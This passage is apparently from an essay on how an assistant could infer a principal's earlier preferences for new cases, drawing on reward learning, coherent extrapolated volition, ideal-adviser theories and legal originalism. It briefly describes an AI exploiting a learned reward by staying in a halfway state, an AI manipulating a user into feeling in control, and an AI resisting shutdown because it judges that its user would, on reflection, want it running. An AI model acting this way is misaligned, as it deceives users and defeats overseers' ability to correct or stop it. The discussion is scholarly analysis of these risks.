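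Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens when an AI gets this wrong in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their example, another Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. Common methods of learning a reward function from people's choices can't distinguish these cases, and tend to assign a high reward to things people chose only as a means to something else.

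Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that even a small confusion can be disastrous. In the common state, the AI receives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a halfway state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the goal in one step, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

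Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible result. Suppose also that the learned reward function gives the halfway state 1 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the AI get that far. Under the learned function, full rounds earn about 0.21 per step, while staying halfway earns 1 per step. The AI therefore stays halfway forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

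The general result uses the value $V_*$ of a state, which measures how much reward the best plan can expect from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average. A learned reward $\hat r$ confuses the true reward $r$ with this value to degree β (beta) if

$$c\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1, and the constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only change the scale and the starting point. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however slight, the AI in the example ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough.

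They also prove that an ordinary learning method can produce this confusion. Suppose people compare single steps and consider what each is likely to lead to, while the method assumes they consider only the immediate reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant, so it captures only how promising each state is. In the three-state example, it again leads to the worst outcome as long as M isn't too small.

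The first and last of these results apply only to the invented example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in, though they think their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They give a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An AI trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

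Ana's assistant faces a simpler version of the problem. If it stored "no machines" as something she wanted for its own sake, it would keep refusing them after her reason for avoiding them had disappeared. Storing it that way would not have changed the assistant's choices while every available machine was dangerous.

### Preferences people form when someone asks

In the example so far, Ana has had fixed values for the assistant to find. But many psychologists think people often construct a preference only when they face a choice. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, a person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs these against each other where possible, and then decides. They argue that a list of past comparisons gives little guidance in a new choice because it leaves out the reasons behind them.

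The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first, although the programmes were the same. In a 2014 study, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the same effect, though smaller.

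If Ana's view of robots works like this, the question partly creates her answer. She might accept a machine when told it carries people safely 999 times in 1,000, and refuse the same machine when told it drops one person in 1,000. If she had no view before hearing either description, neither answer reveals an earlier preference. Giving her both descriptions doesn't remove the difficulty, because the combination is a third description that might also shape her answer.

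The opposing view is that people have stable underlying preferences and that such answers measure them badly. Traditional decision theory assumes stable preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental preferences sometimes change, but they acknowledge that people's information may be the only thing that ever does. If the underlying preferences are stable, an assistant could ask the same question in several ways and treat differences between the answers as noise.

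The 1981 experiment doesn't rule this out. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so many participants may have had no strong preference between them. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have changed their answer with the wording, but the rest might have answered the same either way.

Both views are probably partly right. Ana may have had a firm attachment to her mother's home and a firm horror of falls without ever combining them into an opinion about robots. On 10H, the robot scores 9.7 and the care home 0, so the wording would be unlikely to change her mind. On 5F + 5H, the robot scores 4.7 at the true risk and the care home 5, so the wording might well decide which one she chooses.

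Wording can affect choices with large consequences, not only choices between nearly equal options, where a mistake does little harm. Two options can be hard to compare because they are good in very different ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms. A phrase could sway someone torn between these, and that person would then lead a very different life.

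### Predicting the answer instead

Somebody has to decide which similarities matter even if a developer avoids imaginary conversations in the simplest way, by copying Ana's verdict from the recorded case most like the new one. The same was true of comparing possible worlds. The robot option has the house in common with the arrangement she rated 10, and the lack of familiar company in common with the institution she rated 0. It differs from each in one feature, so finding the closer case requires deciding whether the house or the company matters more.

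A more sophisticated system could train on all of Ana's past answers and estimate the probability that she would accept the robot. It wouldn't need to represent an earlier Ana or a conversation with her, but it would still have all five settings. People might choose them without noticing.

| Setting | What fixes it in a trained predictor |
|---|---|
| Which earlier self | The dates of the answers used for training, and any extra weight on recent ones |
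| Which new facts | What the input mentions about the robot, and what Ana believed when she gave her past answers |
| How the options are described | The wording of the input |
| How long she thinks, and with what help | The conditions in which she gave her past answers, such as quick taps on a screen or long discussions |
| Unstable answers and "I don't know" | The permitted answers, and the rule that turns a probability into a decision |

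Suppose Ana had refused several machines because she wrongly thought they were dangerous. A predictor trained on those refusals would probably predict another refusal. This might accurately forecast what she would have said on the spot, but it would also reproduce her mistake about the risk. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

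The developer could add the safety figures to the input, which might change the prediction, but the developer would then be choosing a setting by hand. If Ana never faced such a correction in the record, the system would have to rely largely on how other people respond to one. The threshold for acting on the prediction is also a choice, though a less visible one. If the system gives a 55% probability that Ana would accept, a rule that acts on anything above 50% treats a nearly even chance as a yes.

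A predictor can produce a number for an unforeseen case without considering what would have happened in other circumstances, so not every verdict requires the machine to compute a counterfactual. The assistant relies on a counterfactual when it acts on that number as Ana's preference, because she never expressed one about the robot.

One advantage of prediction over imagining conversations is that developers can fix the wording and the decision rule in advance and use them for every case. They can also test a predictor's accuracy, but only by comparing its predictions with real people's answers. Whoever collects those answers has to decide what to tell people, how to phrase the options and how to treat "I don't know".

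## How far this inference resembles idealized extrapolation

When Ana made the record, she believed there was a 5% risk that a care robot would drop her mother. An assistant that asks what she would have said if she had known the true risk is reasoning about a version of her who never existed. Idealized extrapolation does that too, and according to claim three, it is the same kind of inference as the assistant's.

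### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is to have box B, and that giving him box A wouldn't really help him. Inferring his volition is already an extrapolation. This is easy to miss because a Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that people just say he wants box B.

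In Yudkowsky's second example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence but must somehow decide what code a powerful AI should run. He would first need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. If he had developed differently, he would probably have written a different AI. Yudkowsky calls the difference between the two examples "distance". An extrapolation is at short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, at medium distance if they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at long distance if they couldn't understand it at all as they are now.

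Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky proposed it as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would replace this goal if people's extrapolated wishes favoured something else. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, as Fred would if he had looked in the boxes, and if they thought faster, which covers both extra time and greater intelligence. It would also treat them as more like the people they wish they were. For instance, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

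People also influence one another as they develop, so the AI extrapolates them together. It acts where the results converge and people's wishes agree, and it leaves options open where the future is still unpredictable. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires should count and whether the AI should rewrite the extrapolation method itself. Yudkowsky acknowledges that programmers still have to choose the first version, and that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each consistent by its own standards.

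### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have proposed a similar account of what is good for one person. According to ideal-adviser theories, something is good for a person if an improved version of that person would advise them to pursue it. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

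The improved self advises the actual self because their needs differ. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that compares these theories with Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person already knows the time and therefore does not want to look it up. In Nagasawa's solution for Brother Fox, the priest in a coma, a competent Fox likewise chooses on behalf of the unconscious one.

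Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable, and the post explains four of his objections. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many possible advisers, and they may disagree. The second and third objections assume that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one may make it impossible to judge another fairly. The adviser would then have to live each life, forget it before the next, and eventually remember them all at once. The second objection is that those memories might be a poor guide to what each life was like at the time, and the third is that the process might drive the adviser mad. Fourth, an adviser used to perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

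Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, summarizes two more objections, both from Connie Rosati. One is that people may not care what their advisers want. Suppose a woman hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the woman herself has none, she may be unmoved by the adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. The other objection is that a single adviser would have to fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity. Appreciating each life takes a certain sort of person, so an adviser who could appreciate both might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

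Different ways of improving the same person might also give different answers. Suppose Ana spends one year working with people who care for the dying and another reading about what children owe their parents. If she did these in the opposite order, she might end up with different values, even after learning the same facts. More information wouldn't show which order was right. The philosopher Michael Smith has some confidence that the desires of fully rational people would converge, but Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith doesn't adequately justify this.

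Letting Ana choose how to be improved doesn't solve the problem. The actual Ana may have no settled view about it, and the assistant couldn't consult an improved Ana without first deciding how to improve her. Her approving of the process afterwards wouldn't be enough either, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve.

### Four levels

An assistant can go slightly or far beyond the record. The table lists four levels and what each assumes about the person whose answer the assistant is looking for.

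| Level | Facts | Thinking time | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the record literally | What the principal knew then | None beyond what went into the record | Unchanged |
| Continuing the record's pattern | What the principal knew then; the interpreter adds a description of the new option | None; the interpreter does the generalizing | Unchanged |
| Asking the earlier person with the relevant facts supplied | The principal's beliefs, corrected and extended where they affect the choice | Enough to take in the facts | Unchanged, unless the facts themselves change it |
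| Asking an improved person after long reflection | Everything, or everything relevant | Years, or no limit | Whatever the reflection leads to, or what the person wished to be |

If Ana's assistant matches her record literally, it can turn down another institution full of strangers, but it can't decide about the robot. If it continues the pattern, 10F leads to the care home and 10H to the robot. If it supplies the facts, it tells Ana the true risk of a fall and imagines her reply. After long reflection, an improved Ana might conclude that her mother should have made the decision, or that she herself had insisted on keeping her mother at home mostly out of guilt.

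A lower level of extrapolation isn't always safer. An assistant that followed Alice's instruction literally would refuse her fast food even if the new drug made it harmless, or if she was ill and dangerously thin.

### The case for a single kind of inference

Carroll and colleagues' notation shows how the levels resemble each other. Let $T$ be whatever change the assistant makes to the earlier person's cognitive state, $\theta_0$, before asking its question. The assistant then consults the reward function $R_{T(\theta_0)}$ instead of $R_{\theta_0}$. For literal matching and for continuing a pattern, $T$ changes nothing. When the assistant supplies facts, $T$ adds or corrects beliefs. When it idealizes the person, $T$ adds years of reflection and perhaps a better character.

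Because θ includes beliefs, an Ana who knows the true risk of a fall is already in a different cognitive state from the Ana of step 0. An assistant that corrects the risk figure has accepted that a different version of Ana will decide, and it then has to settle how much she may differ from the earlier one.

Yudkowsky's examples support this view. His first illustration of extrapolation, Fred and the boxes, only requires supplying a fact. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he describes the method as modeling how a person decides, separating their values from their beliefs, replacing the beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and running the decision again. Someone about to drink bleach, thinking it was water, would then get water. Ana's assistant likewise has to separate her values from her beliefs before it replaces 5% with 0.1%.

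Supplying facts is also hard to separate from improving the person. Suppose the assistant wants Ana to know what her mother's days alone with a robot would be like. She could hear that her mother would be lonely, but to grasp what this means she might have to imagine loneliness more vividly than she ever could, which is Rosati's point about empathy. If the assistant imagines Ana with that ability, it changes her character, but otherwise she decides without fully understanding a relevant fact.

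### Preferences on reflection

Even modest aims can involve idealization. Christiano has argued for AI that serves people's short-term preferences, such as staying in control and being well informed. In a 2019 comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he explained that he still meant "preferences-on-reflection". He pointed out that a user may be unable to tell whether they are in control, so it makes little sense to interpret their preference for control according to their unaided judgement. If Alice's assistant were manipulating her skilfully, for example, she would feel in control. An AI that aimed only to have her say she was in control could succeed by deceiving her.

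Another participant, Issa Rice, listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean in this discussion. The first two were whether preferences are about the near or distant future, and whether an AI uses them to evaluate its next action or to pursue a distant goal. The others were how much the person consulted has reflected, how far ahead the AI searches for plans, whether the person can understand the reasons for a plan or can only evaluate it with help from other AIs, and a technical distinction that Rice wasn't sure how to classify. Christiano replied that "short-term" referred only to the first two, and that "on reflection" meant a lot of reflection. A preference about the near future can therefore still depend on the judgment of an idealized version of the person who has reflected a lot.

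Someone else objected that people like the taste of junk food and avoid it only because of its long-term effects, so an AI serving short-term preferences might conclude that they want it. Christiano answered that people rank what happens in the near future partly by its later consequences. On this view, Alice's wish to avoid a burger tonight would count as a short-term preference, even though her reasons concern her health years from now.

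Rice was still puzzled, because the point of reflection is that people change their minds, so an AI that follows the reflective user is likely to leave the current user unhappy. Wei Dai shared this confusion and gave the example of a shutdown button. Researchers had originally called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperated when people tried to correct it or switch it off. But an AI that believed its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running might resist when the user tried to switch it off.

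Christiano replied that being corrigible differs from satisfying reflective preferences. He added that people might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection, because this would be more robust. That would mean following at least one instruction literally, regardless of what an idealized user would say about it.

Christiano's argument about control shows that Alice's current opinion isn't enough, but it doesn't show that her assistant always has to imagine an improved Alice. If someone told her exactly what the assistant was doing and why, she might recognize the manipulation immediately. Long reflection or outside help becomes necessary only when the explanation is too complicated for her. Wei Dai asked whether the judge in that case, Christiano's hypothetical human, was the user, an overseer inferring what the user wants, or some process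 that was no longer recognizably human.

### Supplying a fact and improving a character

People have good reason to trust an extrapolation to the next point on a graph more than one to the thousandth. A defender of deference who relies on this difference has to explain why improving a person's character is a much larger step than adding a fact.

A new fact can leave a person's goals unchanged, as the true risk of a fall does for Ana. When Yudkowsky removes Fred's hatred of Steve, he sides with one part of Fred against another, which seems right in the case of murder. But someone has to decide which parts of a person to strengthen and which to weaken, and that decision is much harder when a daughter is torn between her mother's comfort and her own career.

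Someone who extrapolates a person's preferences by adding only facts can also ask whether the person would have accepted the result. Yudkowsky recommends that humans not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because he thinks people are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". Under this rule, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees has the final say. Yudkowsky thought AI would need different precautions, but an assistant that defers to earlier preferences could adopt the human rule.

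Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a related limit in Railton's theory. The desires that the informed self can reasonably want the actual person to have depend on what information it could reliably convey to that person. Someone could have taken a minute to tell Ana about the risk of a fall, but nobody could have conveyed to her what she would learn from decades of reflection.

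Telling someone a figure takes only a minute, so researchers can also test predictions about its effect. They can ask people about a robot, give half of them the safety figures, and see whether a model correctly predicts their answers. The test would show whether the model is good at this kind of question, though not whether it is right about the earlier Ana. No comparable test exists for predictions about someone who has reflected for a thousand years.

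The number of facts doesn't measure the size of the change, however. Suppose Ana learned that her mother had always hated living at home and had pretended otherwise for Ana's sake. That one fact could overturn Ana's idea of good care. Still, she might immediately see what followed from it by standards she already had, and by Yudkowsky's definition that would be a short distance. His test of ready agreement therefore separates small changes from large ones better than counting facts does. But the earlier Ana isn't there to agree, so the assistant also has to predict whether she would.

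### Short steps without an ideal

In Armstrong's account, people begin with rough moral rules and work out how to extend them when model splintering makes the rules unclear. They can often recognize a reasonable extension without knowing what perfect values would be, so Armstrong rejects the assumption that extending someone's values means approximating an ideal version of them. Armstrong also argues that no complete moral system currently exists for an AI to approximate.

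An AI also doesn't need to be ready for every possible case. For instance, nobody has to decide how to treat a willing race of slaves unless someone creates one. Armstrong thinks a few reasonable extensions might be enough, or at least that people don't need to solve the whole problem in advance.

This approach has a practical advantage over idealized methods, which may fail to notice when a concept stops working. An ideal reasoner has considered every possible world from the start, so when physics turns out to be different from what people thought, it only adjusts its probabilities and gets no signal that a human value has become ambiguous. A method designed around such changes in understanding could detect the ambiguity.

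Many small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose Ana's assistant scores arrangements by aF + bH, with a + b = 10, and each new case leads it to change a by 0.1, which is too little for anyone to object to. If the changes go up and down at random, a hundred of them will typically move a by about 1, because the total tends to grow only with the square root of the number of steps. If they all go in the same direction, they move a by 10, which is enough to take the assistant from 10F to 10H.

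Checking each step against Ana's record wouldn't reveal the drift, since every formula fits her ratings exactly. The assistant would have to ask whether the earlier Ana, told the relevant facts, would readily accept the whole change since the beginning. This limits how far the extrapolation can move from her original preferences. But a case may eventually come up that she couldn't have judged without long preparation, and the assistant would then have to stop extrapolating. If it continued without her agreement, the result might be wiser, but it would no longer be deferring to her earlier preferences.

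A series of modest corrections is sometimes meant to end in idealized reflection. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes "narrow" value learning, in which an AI learns, for example, that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an AI corrects only errors that the user would recognize as errors. Christiano doubts that there is always a unified fact about what a person wants in the harder cases that an "ambitious" AI would have to decide. But he also suggests that narrow help could remove mistakes from a person's deliberation, and that the outcome of this deliberation could then define what they value.

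Armstrong doesn't think short steps avoid idealization, either. An AI that asks people what they want whenever a concept splinters still has to decide when to ask and how to phrase the question. He wants it to phrase difficult questions so that the answers approximate those of people's idealized selves, and he argues that this is much easier if the AI already knows their extrapolated preferences. One commenter replied that a person can ask sensible questions of someone they want to help without knowing that person's extrapolated preferences. Armstrong thought this would fail with a sufficiently alien being, because the helper would project human assumptions onto it. An AI might likewise project its own assumptions onto people.

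### Which objections carry over

Literal matching avoids the objections to idealization because it doesn't involve a hypothetical person, but it often gives no verdict, or one that the principal would have thought absurd. Continuing a pattern doesn't involve a hypothetical person either, but like idealization it can give conflicting answers, as 10F and 10H show.

Once the assistant supplies facts, other difficulties of idealization arise on a smaller scale. Ana in the first year and Ana in the last may disagree, just as Sobel's advisers do. Nobody can meet the informed Ana to check what she would say. Railton also notes that giving people the information and abilities to judge their interests may disturb the attitudes being measured. He adds that asking people about their preferences already tends to affect their answers, so this problem isn't unique to idealization.

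The other objections mostly don't apply. Ana doesn't have to live several lives, or lose and regain her memory, to hear a safety figure. Learning it won't make her old life seem worthless, and she has good reason to care about the opinion of an Ana who has the same concerns and one fewer mistaken belief. Norlin points out that Rosati argues only against accounts that require full information, and might accept one limited to what a person is capable of knowing. Similarly, the philosopher Mark Murphy, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, where the writer gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument, thinks a theory that requires less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

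An assistant that imagines an improved person faces all these objections, but some are weaker against a practical method than against a theory of value. A theory of what is good for someone has to be right in every case, while *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that an AI needs only reasonable accuracy. The post considers simulating many versions of a person, who would vote and trade. This avoids conflicting advisers and the need for amnesia, but someone has to choose which versions take part. Choosing at random could lead to what the post calls "a vote by the mad" if most of the person's possible lives would drive them mad.

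Another objection concerns cases where the earlier preference was undefined. *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch's example of a watch. Checking the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate.

Giving Ana better information can help the assistant discover what her unstated preference implies. But if she had never distinguished company from place, the assistant can't justify its choice of facts and wording by saying that they make the answer more accurate, because there is no earlier answer to match. In such cases, asking what she would want if she knew one new fact is open to the same objection as asking what she would want after a thousand years of reflection.

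A weaker version of claim three survives. Any verdict that goes beyond the literal record relies on a judgement that the earlier principal never made and cannot confirm. A short extrapolation is usually more trustworthy than a long one if the principal had a definite preference. If she had none, the interpreter's choices help to decide the answer, as they do in idealized extrapolation. The interpreter often can't tell from the record which case applies. Ana's assistant can justify correcting her estimate of the risk because she wanted her mother to be safe, but that wish gives it no similar justification for deciding whether she cared more about the company or the house.

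## The same dispute in the interpretation of laws and constitutions

Ana's assistant has an old record and a new case, and it can't ask the earlier Ana about the case. Judges who apply an old constitution are often in the same position. The United States Constitution gave Congress the power to raise land and naval forces more than a century before the first aeroplane flew. A judge could ask what the framers would have wanted done about an air force. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a judge who does this is following the framers or deciding for them.

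### Originalism

Originalism is the view that a constitution's original meaning, or the intentions of the people who made it, binds later judges. Brest coined the word in *The Misconceived Quest for the Original Understanding* (1980), which criticizes the view. Originalism's main rival, living constitutionalism, holds that a constitution's meaning should develop as circumstances and moral beliefs change.

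The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* (2017 version) explains why some people want a constitution's meaning to be fixed. Citizens disagree deeply about what equality or free expression requires. An originalist judge has to answer only the historical question of what the constitution's authors, or the public of their time, took those words to require. Originalists want a constitution to give politics stable ground rules, like those that let members of a debating society argue about everything else. They fear that judges would otherwise change the constitution to suit their own moral preferences while claiming to interpret it.

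People who want Alice's assistant to defer to her earlier preferences have much the same motive as originalists, and they face a similar complaint. Critics say originalism ties people to the "dead hand of the past", as the initial-reward objective tied Bob to his conspiracy theories.

### A murderer's inheritance

In 1880 Francis Palmer, an elderly farmer in New York State, made a will that left small gifts to his two daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was 16 and afraid of losing the inheritance, poisoned his grandfather. Elmer served four years for second-degree murder. The daughters sued to stop him from inheriting.

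New York's statutes set out how people could make, change and revoke wills, but did not mention heirs who commit murder. The daughters lost in two lower courts and won in the state's highest court in 1889. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Robert Earl conceded that the statutes, "if literally construed", gave the property to the murderer. He argued that the legislators could never have intended this and would have provided for the case if they had thought of it.

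Earl quoted an old test for such cases. The judge should imagine asking the lawmaker whether he meant the law to cover the case, and then supply the answer that the lawmaker, "being an upright and reasonable man, would have given".

This is the kind of question Ana's assistant asks about the earlier Ana, except that the imaginary lawmaker has to be upright and reasonable, whatever the real legislators were like. A judge who is sure that no decent person would let a murderer inherit therefore already knows how the lawmaker would answer. Earl used the test to find out what a real legislature had intended, but in practice it involves some idealization.

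Judge Gray dissented, arguing that the legislature had prescribed exactly how a will could be altered and had left the courts no room to add exceptions. He said that deciding for the daughters would amount to making a new will for Francis, and might give his property to people he would not have chosen. This objection raises the question of what Francis, as well as the legislature, would have wanted. Francis would presumably have cut Elmer out if he had known that Elmer would murder him. His next choice might well have been the daughters, since the will gave them the property if Elmer outlived Francis but died under age, unmarried and childless. But the will made no provision for a murder, so this too is an inference.

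Earl also relied on the common-law maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong, which did not require imagining what the legislators would have wanted. The scholar William Meyer, whose 2024 book on the case the Historical Society cites, suggests that outrage at Elmer's short sentence was the majority's real motive. If so, the judges already held their view and gave it a respectable source by attributing it to hypothetical legislators. The view could still be right, and even a reasonable guess about the legislators, who might have been just as outraged.

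### Deliberate silence and oversight

Canale and Tuzet (2023), in *Legislative intentions and counterfactuals*, argue that the meaning of the statute in *Riggs* came from what the legislature would have intended, and ask whether anyone can determine an intention in that way. The legislators wrote nothing about murdering heirs, as one would expect whichever outcome they would have chosen. If they had thought of such an heir, they might have disinherited him because they wanted wills to carry out the wishes of the dead, or let him inherit because they wanted strict rules for wills and left punishment to the criminal law.

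Canale and Tuzet's *Inferring the Intention* (2010) identifies four ways of arguing from a legislature's silence. Which one a judge uses depends on whether the law's wording covers the case and on whether the judge thinks the lawmakers left it out on purpose.

| | The lawmakers were silent on purpose | The lawmakers overlooked the case |
|---|---|---|
| The wording covers the case | They would have written an exception if they had wanted one, so the rule applies | They would have made an exception, so the rule does not apply |
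| The wording does not cover the case | They would have included it if they had wanted to, so the rule does not apply | They would have included it, so the rule applies |

Earl's argument is the one at the top right, and someone could have used the one at the top left against him. In *Preston v. Palmer*, the 1887 ruling that Earl's court reversed, Landon pointed out that the civil codes of France and Lower Canada expressly barred an heir who had killed the deceased. Since other lawmakers had thought of the problem, New York's might have left out such a rule on purpose. Landon did not draw that conclusion. He wrote that the state had "omitted" to provide for the case, that the courts could not do so in its place, and that the legislature might now want to.

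In *Smith v. United States* (1993), judges of the same court used both arguments in the left-hand column, each side inferring Congress's intention from words it had not written. A federal law imposed an extra penalty on anyone who "uses a firearm" in a drug crime, and Smith had offered to trade a gun for cocaine. The majority reasoned that the trade counted because Congress could have written "as a weapon" if it had wanted to limit the law that way. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether your grandfather's is on display in the hall. As Canale and Tuzet reconstruct Scalia's argument, Congress would have used broader words if it had wanted to cover barter.

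Alice's assistant can at least rule out a deliberate omission. The new drug did not exist when she gave her instruction, so the assistant can't argue that she would have mentioned an exception if she had wanted one. If an option had already been available then, the assistant would have to find out whether she knew about it.

According to Canale and Tuzet, a judge who says that lawmakers overlooked a case must explain why they did and why they would have decided it one way and not the other, and anyone can challenge the explanation. But as with Caesar in Korea, what they would have decided depends on which similarities between the real and imagined situations matter. The context that settles this could be the period when the law was enacted, present-day society or the rest of the legal system. Canale and Tuzet conclude that an argument from oversight is hard to justify unless the people involved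 share a view of what interpretation is for. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar, whom they quote, thinks that such counterfactuals are too vague for the purpose, and that judges who would need them should use some other theory of interpretation.

### Whose answer fills the gap

The most direct objection to hypothetical intent is that the question of what lawmakers would have wanted may have no single answer. An originalist might decide whether a right to free speech covers internet pornography by asking what its framers would have wanted if they had known what people know now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumes that the framers shared one consistent set of purposes and values, although people who agree on a text often have different things in mind. Even an agreed set may support several equally good answers. The judge then has to choose among them, probably guided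 by their own moral views, so the decision attributed to the framers may be the one the judge thinks they should have made.

Asking what people in the past should decide today removes the reason for wanting originalism, which was attractive because it tied judges to facts about what those people really believed and decided. Judges who ask this could stop imagining a conversation with them and make the decision openly.

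Brest's article similarly argues that interpreters who project the attitudes of long-dead people into a future those people could not have envisioned enter a world largely of the interpreters' own making. Scalia, himself an originalist, gave much the same warning about statutes. In a passage quoted in Soames's *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation*, he wrote that a judge looking for what the legislature meant will end up asking what a wise and intelligent person should have meant, and will then conclude that the law means "what you think it ought to mean".

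The objection is strong, but a question without a unique answer can still have many wrong ones. Whatever Ana would have said about robots, she would not have said that her mother should leave relatives and neighbours who were coping well for an institution full of strangers. An interpreter choosing between two remaining readings has some power over the result, but far less than one who can choose any reading. The interpreter's moral views also need not decide between the two, because a court can have a rule for such cases, and Whittington's originalism includes one.

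Lee (1989), in *Statutory interpretation and the counterfactual test for legislative intention*, also thinks critics have dismissed the test in *Riggs* too easily. Lee finds the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's reasons for rejecting it too weak or unsound, but still rejects the test, on grounds Lee considers deeper.

### Abstract and concrete intentions

Even authors who left plenty of evidence of their intentions may have intended the same words at several levels of abstraction. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments". Its authors almost certainly did not mean to ban hanging, which Americans of the time widely considered quick and relatively humane. Suppose a judge today is convinced that all executions are cruel. The authors' concrete intention, to ban the punishments they would have had in mind, permits hanging, but their abstract intention, to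 ban whatever is cruel and unusual, forbids it if the judge is right.

Dworkin argued that judges should follow the abstract intention. Whittington, in *Dworkin's "Originalism"*, sets out several versions of the argument before attacking them. In one, the framers must have meant a general principle because they chose general words, when they could have listed the punishments they wanted to ban, just as they wrote that a president must be at least thirty-five. In a second version, Dworkin grants that the framers genuinely had both intentions. No historical discovery could then show which was the "true" one, so the judge has to choose between them on grounds of political morality.

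Whittington replies that the breadth of an intention is a historical question that theorizing about abstract words cannot settle. He thinks anyone who prefers the broad principle should argue directly that judges ought to put what is good above what the founders intended, rather than stretch those intentions to include modern ideas.

The *Constitutionalism* entry describes a thought experiment in which we bring a constitution's authors back to life and convince them, with sound arguments, that capital punishment is cruel. They would probably answer that they had meant to ban what is really cruel, not what they mistakenly believed was cruel. This seems plausible, but it depends on giving them moral arguments as well as facts, and on assuming that the arguments are sound. A judge who relies on this example must already believe that capital punishment is cruel.

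Alice's instruction can also be read at different levels of generality. Her two senses of "unhealthy" lead to opposite conclusions about a burger eaten with the new drug. At a more general level, she wanted the assistant to keep her from things that were bad for her, but an assistant that followed this description could interfere with her friendships and working hours. As the description becomes more general, the assistant has to decide more questions that the record doesn't settle.

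Canale and Tuzet mention a criterion from the legal philosopher José Juan Moreso, who would settle doubts about a text at the level of detail the text itself uses. Alice said "unhealthy", which points to damage to her health and not to other things that might be bad for her. But she was talking to an assistant, and may not have chosen the word as carefully as a legislator drafting a statute would. The criterion doesn't help Ana's assistant either, because "at home" and "with familiar people" are equally specific.

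### What originalists can reply

Many originalists avoid hypothetical intent by relying on what the words publicly meant at the time. That meaning can stay fixed while it comes to apply to new things, just as Alice's instruction already covers a greasy burger that nobody has cooked yet. They prefer public meaning to intentions partly because evidence of what long-dead lawmakers intended is often poor, and because people can't obey a law whose meaning depends on facts they can't find out.

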